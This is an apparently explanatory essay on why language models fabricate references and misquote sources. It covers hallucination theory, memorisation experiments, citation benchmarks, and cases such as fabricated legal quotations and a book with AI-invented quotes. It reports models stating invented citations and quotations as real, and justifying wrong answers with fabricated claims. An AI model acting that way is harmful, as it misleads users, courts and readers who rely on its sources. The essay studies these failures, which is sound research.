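In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The main experimental test is in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on lists of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by repeating some facts more than others. As that rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

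The direction agrees with the theory, but the numbers are weaker evidence for the bound itself. When every fact is a singleton, an error rate of 50 per cent satisfies the theorem only if miscalibration accounts for roughly the other 50 percentage points, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Because the coefficients varied so much between models and datasets, they tested only the general relationship. Another weakness is that bigram models can join the first half of one true entry to the second half of another, and models that used more of the preceding text made fewer errors on the same data.

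Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 made-up biographies, and again found fewer false statements when the data contained fewer singletons. In T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it wrote those more often and uncertain ones less often. The theory predicts this trade of calibration for accuracy. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the published paper, and all four models are tiny by current standards, so an independent test on a larger model would be useful.

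Using Kalai and Vempala's original assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) proved that a model that produces statements outside its training data almost certainly produces false ones too, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. Miscalibration helps only if it restricts the model to things it has already seen, as repetition did in T5-Small.

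Das and Srivastava call two of the original assumptions "significant simplifications", namely that the model writes without a prompt and that all the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues later added prompts, and false statements in the training text should only make fabrication more common. For references, a more doubtful assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The false citations in *Mata* paired volumes with fitting years, and researchers tend to publish in their own field, so a model can guess some details much better than chance. Such regularities weaken Kalai and Vempala's bound, but page numbers and the final digits of many DOIs are closer to arbitrary.

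### References: regular form, arbitrary details

Neither theory paper measures how often models invent references, so this paragraph applies their argument to that case. The form of a reference appears millions of times in training text, so a model can learn it as thoroughly as it learns spelling, but a particular combination of authors, title and DOI may appear only once or not at all. A model trained to predict text will then format the reference correctly and fill it with plausible details.

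Kalai and Vempala themselves doubt that singletons explain invented titles. Most publications should appear in the training data more than once, because authors list their papers on CVs and university pages, and several competing indexes are meant to include everything. The singleton rate for titles would then be low, and the bound would require few errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead, because a model's weights have to store a great deal besides titles. In the later paper's terms, invented titles would then be errors caused by a poor model, and a better model might not make them.

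The singleton argument may still apply to some citations, for two reasons. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent papers, which few other documents have cited, and both large audits of models found more failures on recent work. Their bound also applies separately to each type of fact. Dozens of reference lists may repeat a paper's title while most omit its DOI, so the singleton rate could be low for titles and high for DOIs. Neither paper measures these rates.

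The theorem also fits some requests better than others. It assumes that a question has one right answer, as "What is the DOI of this paper?" does. "Give me ten papers on harbour sediments" has many, and a model could answer it safely by listing papers that appear often in its training data. Missing facts force an error only when the model has to go beyond those papers, for example when the user wants ten and it can recall only six.

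The more fields a reference has, the less likely a model is to get all of them right. Suppose a user supplies the title of a paper, "Seasonal drift in harbour sediments", and asks for the full reference. The paper and the probabilities below are invented for this example.

| Field | Chance that it is right, if all earlier fields are right | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 85% | 85% |
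| Journal | 85% | 72% |
| Year | 90% | 65% |
| Pages | 40% | 26% |
| DOI | 50% | 13% |

The model correctly fills in most of the fields that a reader would recognise, but only about one entry in eight is completely right. Page numbers are wrong most often because they are the hardest to infer from the other fields.

This multiplication is exact because each percentage already takes the earlier fields into account. Multiplying the overall accuracy of each field gives too low a figure when errors occur together, as they did in Rao and Callison-Burch's test. For example, a model might get each of five fields right 98 per cent of the time for the half of papers it knows well, and 40 per cent of the time for the rest. Its average accuracy per field is 69 per cent. If the fields were independent, 16 per cent of its entries would be fully correct (0.69⁵). The real figure is 46 per cent, almost all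 of it from the papers the model knows well.

### Commitment to an early guess

Each field in a citation also depends on the ones before it, because the model writes them in order and uses what it has already written as context. Once a model has written "*Varghese* v.", the most likely continuation is a second party, then a volume, a reporter and a page. Legal writers hardly ever stop partway through a citation to say that the case doesn't exist. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a continuation like "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training data contain no such retractions. The same is true after an author's name at the start of a reference, so a model can decline most easily before it writes the first name in a citation.

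Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one token at a time does not in itself cause errors. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities. A model that matched a body of true text perfectly would begin a case name only when a real case could follow. Committing to a first token leads to errors only if the model can't compute at that point whether it will be able to finish truthfully. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that computational limits may put transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in this position.

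In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues chose questions to create this difficulty. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. A transformer can't reliably settle the prime and flight questions in the time it takes to write one token, but both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6 per cent, and every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

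Zhang and colleagues then started a new session and asked each model about the false claim alone, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. The models had apparently generated these claims because they fit an answer already given. The follow-up questions concerned only false claims, so a tendency to answer "no" may have inflated these figures. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. In the answers that were still wrong, a false step in the reasoning usually led to more false steps.

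This result doesn't fully apply to citations. A model can check a division in a new session by redoing the arithmetic, but it can check a citation only from memory. When Xu and colleagues had models judge isolated references, the models did worse than chance. So even if a model invents a case because of what it wrote earlier in its answer, it may still judge the case to be real in a new session.

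Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied how uncertain models are while they make an error. They used answers in which annotators had marked the false passages, typically six to eight tokens long, and measured how widely four open models spread their probability at each token. At the first token of a false passage, this measure separated false tokens from correct ones with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the remaining tokens, the score was only slightly above 0.5. The models were often unsure when they began an error and then continued about as confidently as if they were right, although the strength of the signal at the first token varied a lot between responses.

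*Varghese* would fit this pattern if ChatGPT was uncertain when it chose the name and much less uncertain when it added "v.". References may differ a little from ordinary sentences because each arbitrary field requires a new choice. Uncertainty would then be expected to return at the page number, for example. Snel and Oh's data, which consist of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, don't test this.

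A model can produce a wrong token even when it gave substantial probability to the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines the step at which a model settles on its answer, including in such cases. In one example, an early step sets the subject as Britain, a later step selects the name "Nicola", and the tokens in between follow from the grammar.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, uses similar observations to criticise the theory of Kalai and colleagues. If models hallucinated only because of gaps in what training had supplied, he argues, they would not fabricate around facts they have learned, and one fabrication would not make the next more likely. The criticism shows that the theory is incomplete, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which sets only a lower bound and so allows for other causes. Kalai and colleagues list several.

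Chakrabarti measured the second effect in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one about thirteen times larger. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 29 per cent in the larger one. Multiplying by the two factors gives roughly 80 and 50 per cent after an unsupported claim. The larger model therefore made unsupported claims less often in both situations, although its rate rose more after an error. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, which seems too strong given these rates.

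Errors can also cluster simply because one part of a topic is hard. To test whether one error causes the next, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to score the possible next tokens after an unsupported claim, and lowered the probability of those on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the unsupported claims that would have followed immediately. The result is better evidence of a causal chain than the clustering, although some of the improvement may come from knowledge that the stronger model supplied through its scores.

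Writing out long reasoning before answering gives a model more chances to notice an early mistake, but also to build on it. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example of each from the same small model, on a maths problem with an irrelevant detail added. In one response the model checked its work and corrected the mistake, while in the other it went back to a faulty step and relied on it. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reflection can raise a model's confidence in a false claim. A model may therefore keep a citation it has started to treat as real, even after extra reasoning.

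## Why quotations from memory drift from the original wording

A model must get perhaps half a dozen details exactly right in a reference, but dozens in a two-sentence quotation, because every word has to match the source. When the source isn't in the context, the model has to produce those words from its parameters, which can encode what a text says without encoding its exact wording.

### Meaning and wording

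Training text repeats ideas far more often than it repeats exact wording. Reviews, lectures and encyclopedia entries paraphrase the argument of a well-known book, and a model can learn the argument from any of them, but it can learn the book's wording only from text that reproduces it. A model may therefore summarise a book correctly and still be unable to quote a line of it.

A sentence's meaning limits its wording but rarely determines it. If a sentence has five places where either of two words would do, such as "begin" or "start", there are 2⁵ = 32 versions with the same meaning, and the author wrote only one. A model that has retained the exact meaning but none of the wording would produce the author's version about 3 per cent of the time, if all versions were equally likely. The other 31 would be good paraphrases, but any of them would be a fabricated quotation if it appeared in quotation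 marks.

Some fabricated quotations are real passages with a few words changed. Others are wholly invented.

### The arithmetic of exact wording

If a model has a 0.98 probability of picking each token of a quotation correctly, given that all the earlier tokens are correct, its probability of getting a 30-token quotation (a little over 20 English words) entirely right is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. It would get almost half of such quotations wrong.

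| Chance that each token is right | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A per-token probability near 98 per cent is realistic even for a famous book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely various models were to reproduce the next 50 tokens of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. The best result, from a first-generation Llama model with 30 billion weights, was 35.2 per cent. Spread evenly over the 50 tokens, that is about 97.9 per cent per token. Cooper and colleagues count the passage as memorised, although the model would get at least one token wrong roughly two times out of three.

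In practice, errors cluster in some quotations, as they do in the fields of a reference, because a model has learned some texts far better than others. Suppose its accuracy per token is 99.99 per cent on nine quotations and 80 per cent on a tenth. The average is still 98 per cent, but the tenth quotation will almost always be wrong, and about 90 per cent of the quotations will be fully right, instead of the 55 per cent expected if accuracy were uniform.

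Errors also cluster at particular points in a quotation. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" in "in spite of". If 28 of the 30 tokens are 99.9 per cent certain and the other two are 75 per cent certain, the chance of a perfect quotation is again about 55 per cent (0.999²⁸ × 0.75²), but nearly every mistake starts at one of those two tokens.

One wrong word can change the words that follow it. The 23rd Psalm begins "The Lord is my shepherd; I shall not want" in the King James Bible and "The Lord is my shepherd, I lack nothing" in the New International Version. The wording is the same through "I". If a model asked for the King James text writes "lack" next, it will probably continue with "nothing" to fit what it has already written.

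### Which wording a model memorises

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a long run of training text exactly. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied it with Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. They took partly trained models and continued training them twice, once on the original data and once with new passages inserted at chosen intervals. The passages came from web pages published after the original data were collected, so any difference between the two models had to come from the insertions.

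The models learned very little from seeing a passage once. At best, a model with 6.9 billion weights could then reproduce about 12 tokens in a row from an ordinary passage, and about 5 from a passage whose tokens the researchers had shuffled. The model reached 12 when it trained on 128 texts at a time. The effect shrank as that number grew, and Pythia's original training used 1,024.

The models memorised much more with repetition. A model with 2.8 billion weights memorised longer stretches after 20 repetitions than one with 160 million weights did after 40. Models that had trained for longer also memorised more from the same number of repetitions. Ordinary passages were generally easier to memorise than shuffled ones, which suggests that better models have an advantage because they can already predict more of the words in a passage and have fewer left to memorise.

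Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied what Pythia models had memorised from their normal training data. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Most of the memorised passages had at least six duplicates in the data, and the team calls reproducing these "recitation". Bible verses, software licences and website boilerplate are typical. "Reconstruction" covers predictable patterns, such as numbered lists, which a model can complete without having seen them. Everything else is "recollection", which made up 4.5 per cent of the memorised passages in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, and 11.3 per cent in the largest, with 12 billion.

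Extra copies of a passage made a model more likely to memorise it, but above five duplicates, further copies made little difference. Among passages with few duplicates, those containing rare words were less likely to be memorised. This is a problem for quotations because people often quote a sentence for an unusual word.

The recollected passages suggest that a model can learn wording from very few exposures, but this need not contradict Huang and colleagues. They inspected the rarest passages that their 6.9-billion-weight model had memorised and found an ordinary explanation for all of them. Just over half were filled-in templates, a fifth were slight variants of more common text, and the rest were regular series or combinations of common patterns. The model could already write some of the passages before it saw them in training. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorise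 an arbitrary sentence that it sees once. Much larger models may need fewer repetitions, but neither team tested any.

Many of the recollected passages in natural language were legal or religious texts. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised small differences between versions, such as the translation of a verse or the numbering of a legal clause. This would help a model quote accurately if it could always keep the versions apart. When it can't, it may produce a real verse from the wrong translation, or a blend that appears in no edition.

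Models also reproduce a text more exactly when more of it is already in the context. Cooper and colleagues gave models between 25 and 800 tokens from a book and found that longer excerpts led to more exact continuations, although the gains levelled off. Prashanth and colleagues found that an unusual opening helped, probably because only one continuation follows it. Somebody who asks a chatbot what a psychologist has written about emotions gives it a topic but none of her words. Models therefore probably quote less accurately in ordinary use than in memorisation studies, except when a request names a well-known passage.

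### Where the wording is stored

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model stores a memorised passage as a single item that the opening words retrieve. If it does, every later word should depend on the hidden states of the opening. While a model was producing a memorised passage, they replaced the hidden state of one opening token with one from unrelated text and checked whether the next word changed. They repeated this for each opening token and each layer.

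No single hidden state held the whole passage, and many of the later words stayed the same no matter which hidden state was replaced. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and the object of a sentence depended on the verb before it. Words that did depend on the opening of the passage usually drew on hidden states in the middle layers, which represent something more abstract than individual tokens.

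A comparison model that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. For the rest, Huang and colleagues copied hidden states from the model that had memorised the text into the comparison model. The comparison model could then produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the comparison model used its own weights for that layer. A few early layers differed more between the two models and may hold some of the memorised information. Earlier studies had disagreed about which components store it.

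Most of these measurements come from a model with 160 million weights, and only some were repeated on a larger one. They suggest that a model remembers part of a passage and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction, which would explain altered quotations. Prediction would get the author's expected words right but replace less likely words that the model hadn't memorised with more usual ones. Huang and colleagues did not examine misquotations, so nobody has yet confirmed that errors follow this pattern.

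### How much of a book models can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues examined 200 books and 14 open models. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly when choosing tokens with the usual randomness. The table shows what share of two novels lies within passages above a certain probability. The three models in the table had all trained on a collection containing both books.

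| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most books looked more like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled at random from the whole collection, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A model's average is therefore a poor guide to how well it can quote a particular book. Size alone doesn't determine how much of a book a model memorises either, since the much smaller Pythia model did slightly better than Llama 3.1 on *Sandman Slim* at the 50 per cent level.

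The results for *Harry Potter* also show that a model can memorize the right wording and still misquote it. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the true next token is the most likely one for Llama 3.1 70B throughout the book, so software that always chose the most likely token would reproduce the book. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness. With that randomness, the model would alter a 50-token passage more often than not in 57 per cent of the book.

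A model may memorise some parts of a book but not others. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but it could not reproduce some passages however much of the preceding text it was given. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four small parts of the collection. All four were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi 4 had presumably learned from other places on the web. A model is most likely to quote a line correctly when it has been widely copied.

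A model has practically no chance of getting 50 tokens right from a text that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, even when the models were given the preceding pages. Shorter quotations would have better odds, but information about an author's style, characters and plot is not enough for a model to reproduce the author's exact sentences.

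The models in these experiments had no chatbot training. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the models behind four chatbots. Given a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77 and 70 per cent of the *Harry Potter* book almost word for word, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. Most of the team's experiments across eleven books recovered 10 per cent or less.

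### Tests of quotation accuracy

Memorisation studies measure exact matches, so they don't distinguish a quotation with one word changed from a complete invention. A direct test would be to ask a chatbot without web search for quotations from named sources, then sort the answers into exact, altered and invented. Few such tests exist, and there appear to be no published rates for all three outcomes across different kinds of text.

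The Quran has a standard Arabic text, so software can check a quoted verse against it letter by letter. Hadiths, reports of what Muhammad said and did, are harder to check because the same report often exists in several wordings. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) describes IslamicEval 2025, a competition in which research teams' systems had to detect and correct hallucinated verses and Hadiths. Such a competition measures how well the detectors work, but not how often chatbots misquote scripture when people ask for it.

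*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested models on Islamic law. When asked to attribute a position to its source, the models hallucinated in 24 to 64 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Hallucination rates averaged 50 to 70 per cent on two tasks that required precise knowledge of the texts, such as listing the conditions attached to a rule. Models hallucinated very little on a more complex task that left room for flexible reasoning. One would expect this if models remember the substance of a text better than its details. However, the benchmark counts wrong rules as well as wrong sources, and it does not test quotations.

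For the Bible and speeches, the best evidence is the handful of famous passages that Phi 4 reproduced, which doesn't give an error rate. There seems to be no error rate for poetry either. For court judgments, the evidence consists of failures that somebody noticed. Material from APTA (2025), the American Public Transportation Association, reproduces an appeals court's opinion in an otherwise ordinary employment dispute. The judges published it because nearly all the case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated and did not appear in the cited cases "or anywhere else". The brief shows how bad the problem can get, but it attracted attention because it was so bad, so it can't be treated as typical of legal quotations.

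### Misquotation in a book and in a brief

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit, admitted that the faulty quotations in *The Future of Truth* came from AI tools. Reporters had found more than half a dozen, alongside many accurate ones, in the parts they reviewed, according to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. The faulty quotations range from real words in the wrong place to complete invention.

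Rosenbaum credited a quotation to *Artificial Unintelligence*, a book by Meredith Broussard of New York University, but she had said the words in a 2023 radio interview. The philosopher Lee McIntyre confirmed part of a quotation attributed to him, the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy", but not the continuation, in which falsehood serves "to displace truth as a societal value". The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words Rosenbaum attributed to her, which compare a language model to a mirror. Two quotations credited to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, do not appear in that book.

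The people quoted also disagreed about how much the errors distorted their ideas. McIntyre found everything the reporters had flagged "concordant with my work" and thought the invented phrase would be an acceptable description of his views without quotation marks. The phrase is close to the paraphrase one would expect from a model that has learned his argument but not his exact words. The quotation invented for Barrett, which begins "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth", got her meaning wrong as well as her wording, since she said she does not regard emotions as reactions at all.

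Rosenbaum said he had used chatbots for research, writing and editing, but did not say whether they had searched the web or been given documents, so memory may not explain every error. Broussard's remark in particular may have come from a web page that a chatbot found.

Removing the quotation marks would have fixed the McIntyre passage but not Barrett's. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, removed the quotation marks from quotations that also misstated the law. When the defendants pointed out that the false statements remained, he replied that the cited authorities "are real" and supported his arguments, and he accused the other side of seeking an advantage. In July 2026 Vice Chancellor Will ordered him to explain the correction and to say whether he had personally read the opinions when he made it. Because he had blamed the original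 oversight on a paralegal's review, she also ordered him to describe the checks done before filing. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the court eventually fined Rollo but not his firm.

The errors in *Leiske* may not have come from memory alone either. Brinsa recounts that Rollo had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense arguments. Condensing an argument changes its wording, so even a faithful summary becomes a misquotation when it is put in quotation marks. The line credited to *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* was not a faithful summary.

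### Copyright safeguards and paraphrase

AI companies have a legal reason to stop chatbots from reproducing long copyrighted passages, and they train models to refuse requests for them. Models might also learn from this training to avoid an author's exact words, and so reword even the short, legitimate quotations that users ask for while keeping the quotation marks.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training models not to reproduce copyrighted text makes them paraphrase quotations. Ahmed and colleagues found that two models refused to continue a book, which is different from offering a paraphrase as a quotation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can restore verbatim recall of copyrighted books, so a model may still hold wording that it does not normally produce. Neither result shows how copyright training affects a two-sentence quotation. Researchers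 could test a model before and after copyright training on short quotations from recent books and from books that are out of copyright. If the training causes paraphrase, accuracy should fall mainly for the recent books.

The court cases show that training models not to reproduce copyrighted text can't be the whole explanation. AI tools have attributed invented sentences to judges, even though judges' opinions are not protected by copyright in the United States.

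## How the training data decide which sources are invented

A language model may cite one paper correctly and invent another, partly because its training text mentioned some works and subjects more often than others. Outsiders can't count these mentions for most models, so researchers use substitutes, such as the number of publications on a topic or the number of times other papers have cited a work.

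### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews with at least 20 references each. Two reviews covered major depression (well known and heavily researched), two covered binge eating disorder (less so), and two covered body dysmorphic disorder (the least familiar of the three). For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other was about digital treatments. The team then looked up all 176 references by hand.

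| Disorder | References that did not exist | Real references with errors | Fully correct references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 4 of 68 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |

The effect of a narrower subject was less clear. For binge eating disorder, the share of invented references rose from 17 per cent in the general review to 46 per cent in the one on digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32 to 24 per cent, although very few trials of digital treatments for that disorder exist. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and the last review had just 17 references, so one unusual response could have changed the result. They also found that 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles,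 so a working DOI is poor evidence that a reference is genuine.

The rate of invented references also depends on the model. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that in neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, 27 per cent of GPT's references and 50 per cent of Grok's did not exist.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of topic and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software compared each reference with several databases, field by field, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 open models of known size, the best fit was:

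quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion weights, the formula predicts a quality of 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. With 405 billion weights, the predictions rise to 0.81 and 0.35. Making a model ten times larger improves the predicted quality as much as switching to a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

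In the formula, model size alone explains 42 per cent of the variation in quality, and adding topic raises this to 60 per cent. Of all 38 models, 37 tended to do better on topics with more publications. The best performer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights, 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, but they suggest that scaling up is an expensive way to fix references on obscure subjects.

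Smith co-founded the company that made the checking software, so the other four researchers tested it against human judgements. In 301 ratings, the software never marked an invented reference as real, though it failed to confirm 17 real ones. A more serious problem is that the size of a literature only roughly measures a model's exposure to its papers. A large field has more famous papers, and a model needs to cite only ten of them. The results show that models give better references on big topics, but not that they cite a typical paper in a big field more accurately than one in a small field.

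Smith and colleagues explain their formula by superposition, the idea that a model stores more facts than its hidden states have dimensions. Facts therefore share dimensions, and recalling one partly activates others. If the directions representing facts are close to random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling N would halve the interference. Frequent mentions strengthen a fact's own signal, and the model recalls the fact when that signal exceeds the interference. The data are consistent with this account, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

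### Highly cited papers

A paper's citation count better indicates how often it appeared in a model's training data. In the same study, the references that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. The larger model could recall less-cited papers.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described real papers but contained at least one error, and 17 matched no real paper. References to real papers were closer to the true entry when the paper was highly cited, with a correlation of 0.75 between this closeness and the logarithm of the citation count.

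Niimi identifies two thresholds. Once a paper has about 90 citations, GPT-4.1 begins to move from composing a plausible entry to recalling the real one, and above 1,248 it reproduces entries almost verbatim. The second threshold is doubtful. 1,248 is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a group whose entries GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly, and the model still made mistakes on papers with many more citations. It gave the wrong year, venue and final author for a paper with 12,218.

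Models need more exposure to get some parts of a citation right than others. Titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in ordinary prose but seldom give page numbers outside reference lists.

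The accuracy of the year did not depend on a paper's citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was active, but the prompt may have caused the errors. Its template showed 2023 as the sample year, and all four faulty entries in Niimi's table of errors are dated 2023. In Linardon and colleagues' test, only 23 per cent of the real references had the wrong year.

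Fame can also cause errors when several well-known works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", made up of familiar parts. The citation had Goodfellow's team as authors, the journal of the 2020 paper, and a subtitle typical of a survey article.

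### Known authors, unknown papers

Models often learn an author or subject much better than the individual works. Suppose a hydrologist has written 40 papers, and each appears in 25 training documents. The hydrologist's name then occurs 1,000 times, but each title only 25 times. If a model needed about 100 mentions to learn a name or a title (a made-up threshold), it would learn the name, along with the usual co-authors, journals and subjects, but none of the titles. It could then write a convincing reference to a paper the hydrologist never wrote. Models also have an internal signal that a name is familiar, which may make them more likely to answer.

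In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases and returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The paper doesn't exist, but some of the listed surnames belong to real researchers, the title begins like that of a real paper, and the journal is real.

Smaller models have fewer names and titles to combine. When Smith and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights for references on political science, eight of the nine it gave were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Larger Llama models fabricated less, but a middle group remained at every size.

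| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The middle column includes real papers with wrong details, but also entries that happen to resemble an unrelated paper. Lack of knowledge almost never led to a refusal. Smith and colleagues report one refusal in 912 requests to the 38 models, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration. Their prompt demanded ten references and forbade commentary, which left little room for acknowledging gaps in knowledge.

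A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's preceding text, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of the questions reversed the fact, asking, for example, which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

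GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular ones, but it could recall only 63.3 per cent of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6 per cent of the stored popular ones. When models built for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but a much smaller share of the facts they had not stored.

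The model may therefore invent some details when it has stored the correct ones but can't retrieve them. However, Calderon and colleagues did not test references, and a page number in a little-read journal probably appears in far fewer places than most facts on Wikipedia. The model is more likely to lack such details altogether.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model less accurate. The examples often come from human writers or other models and may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. In 2023 John Schulman of OpenAI and others suggested that such examples teach a model to make things up, because they reward it for stating things it has no basis for.

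Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and classed the question as unknown if no response was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets with different shares of unknown questions, and tested it on questions outside those sets.

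The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown questions did almost no harm to accuracy, but accuracy fell as the model went on to memorise their answers.

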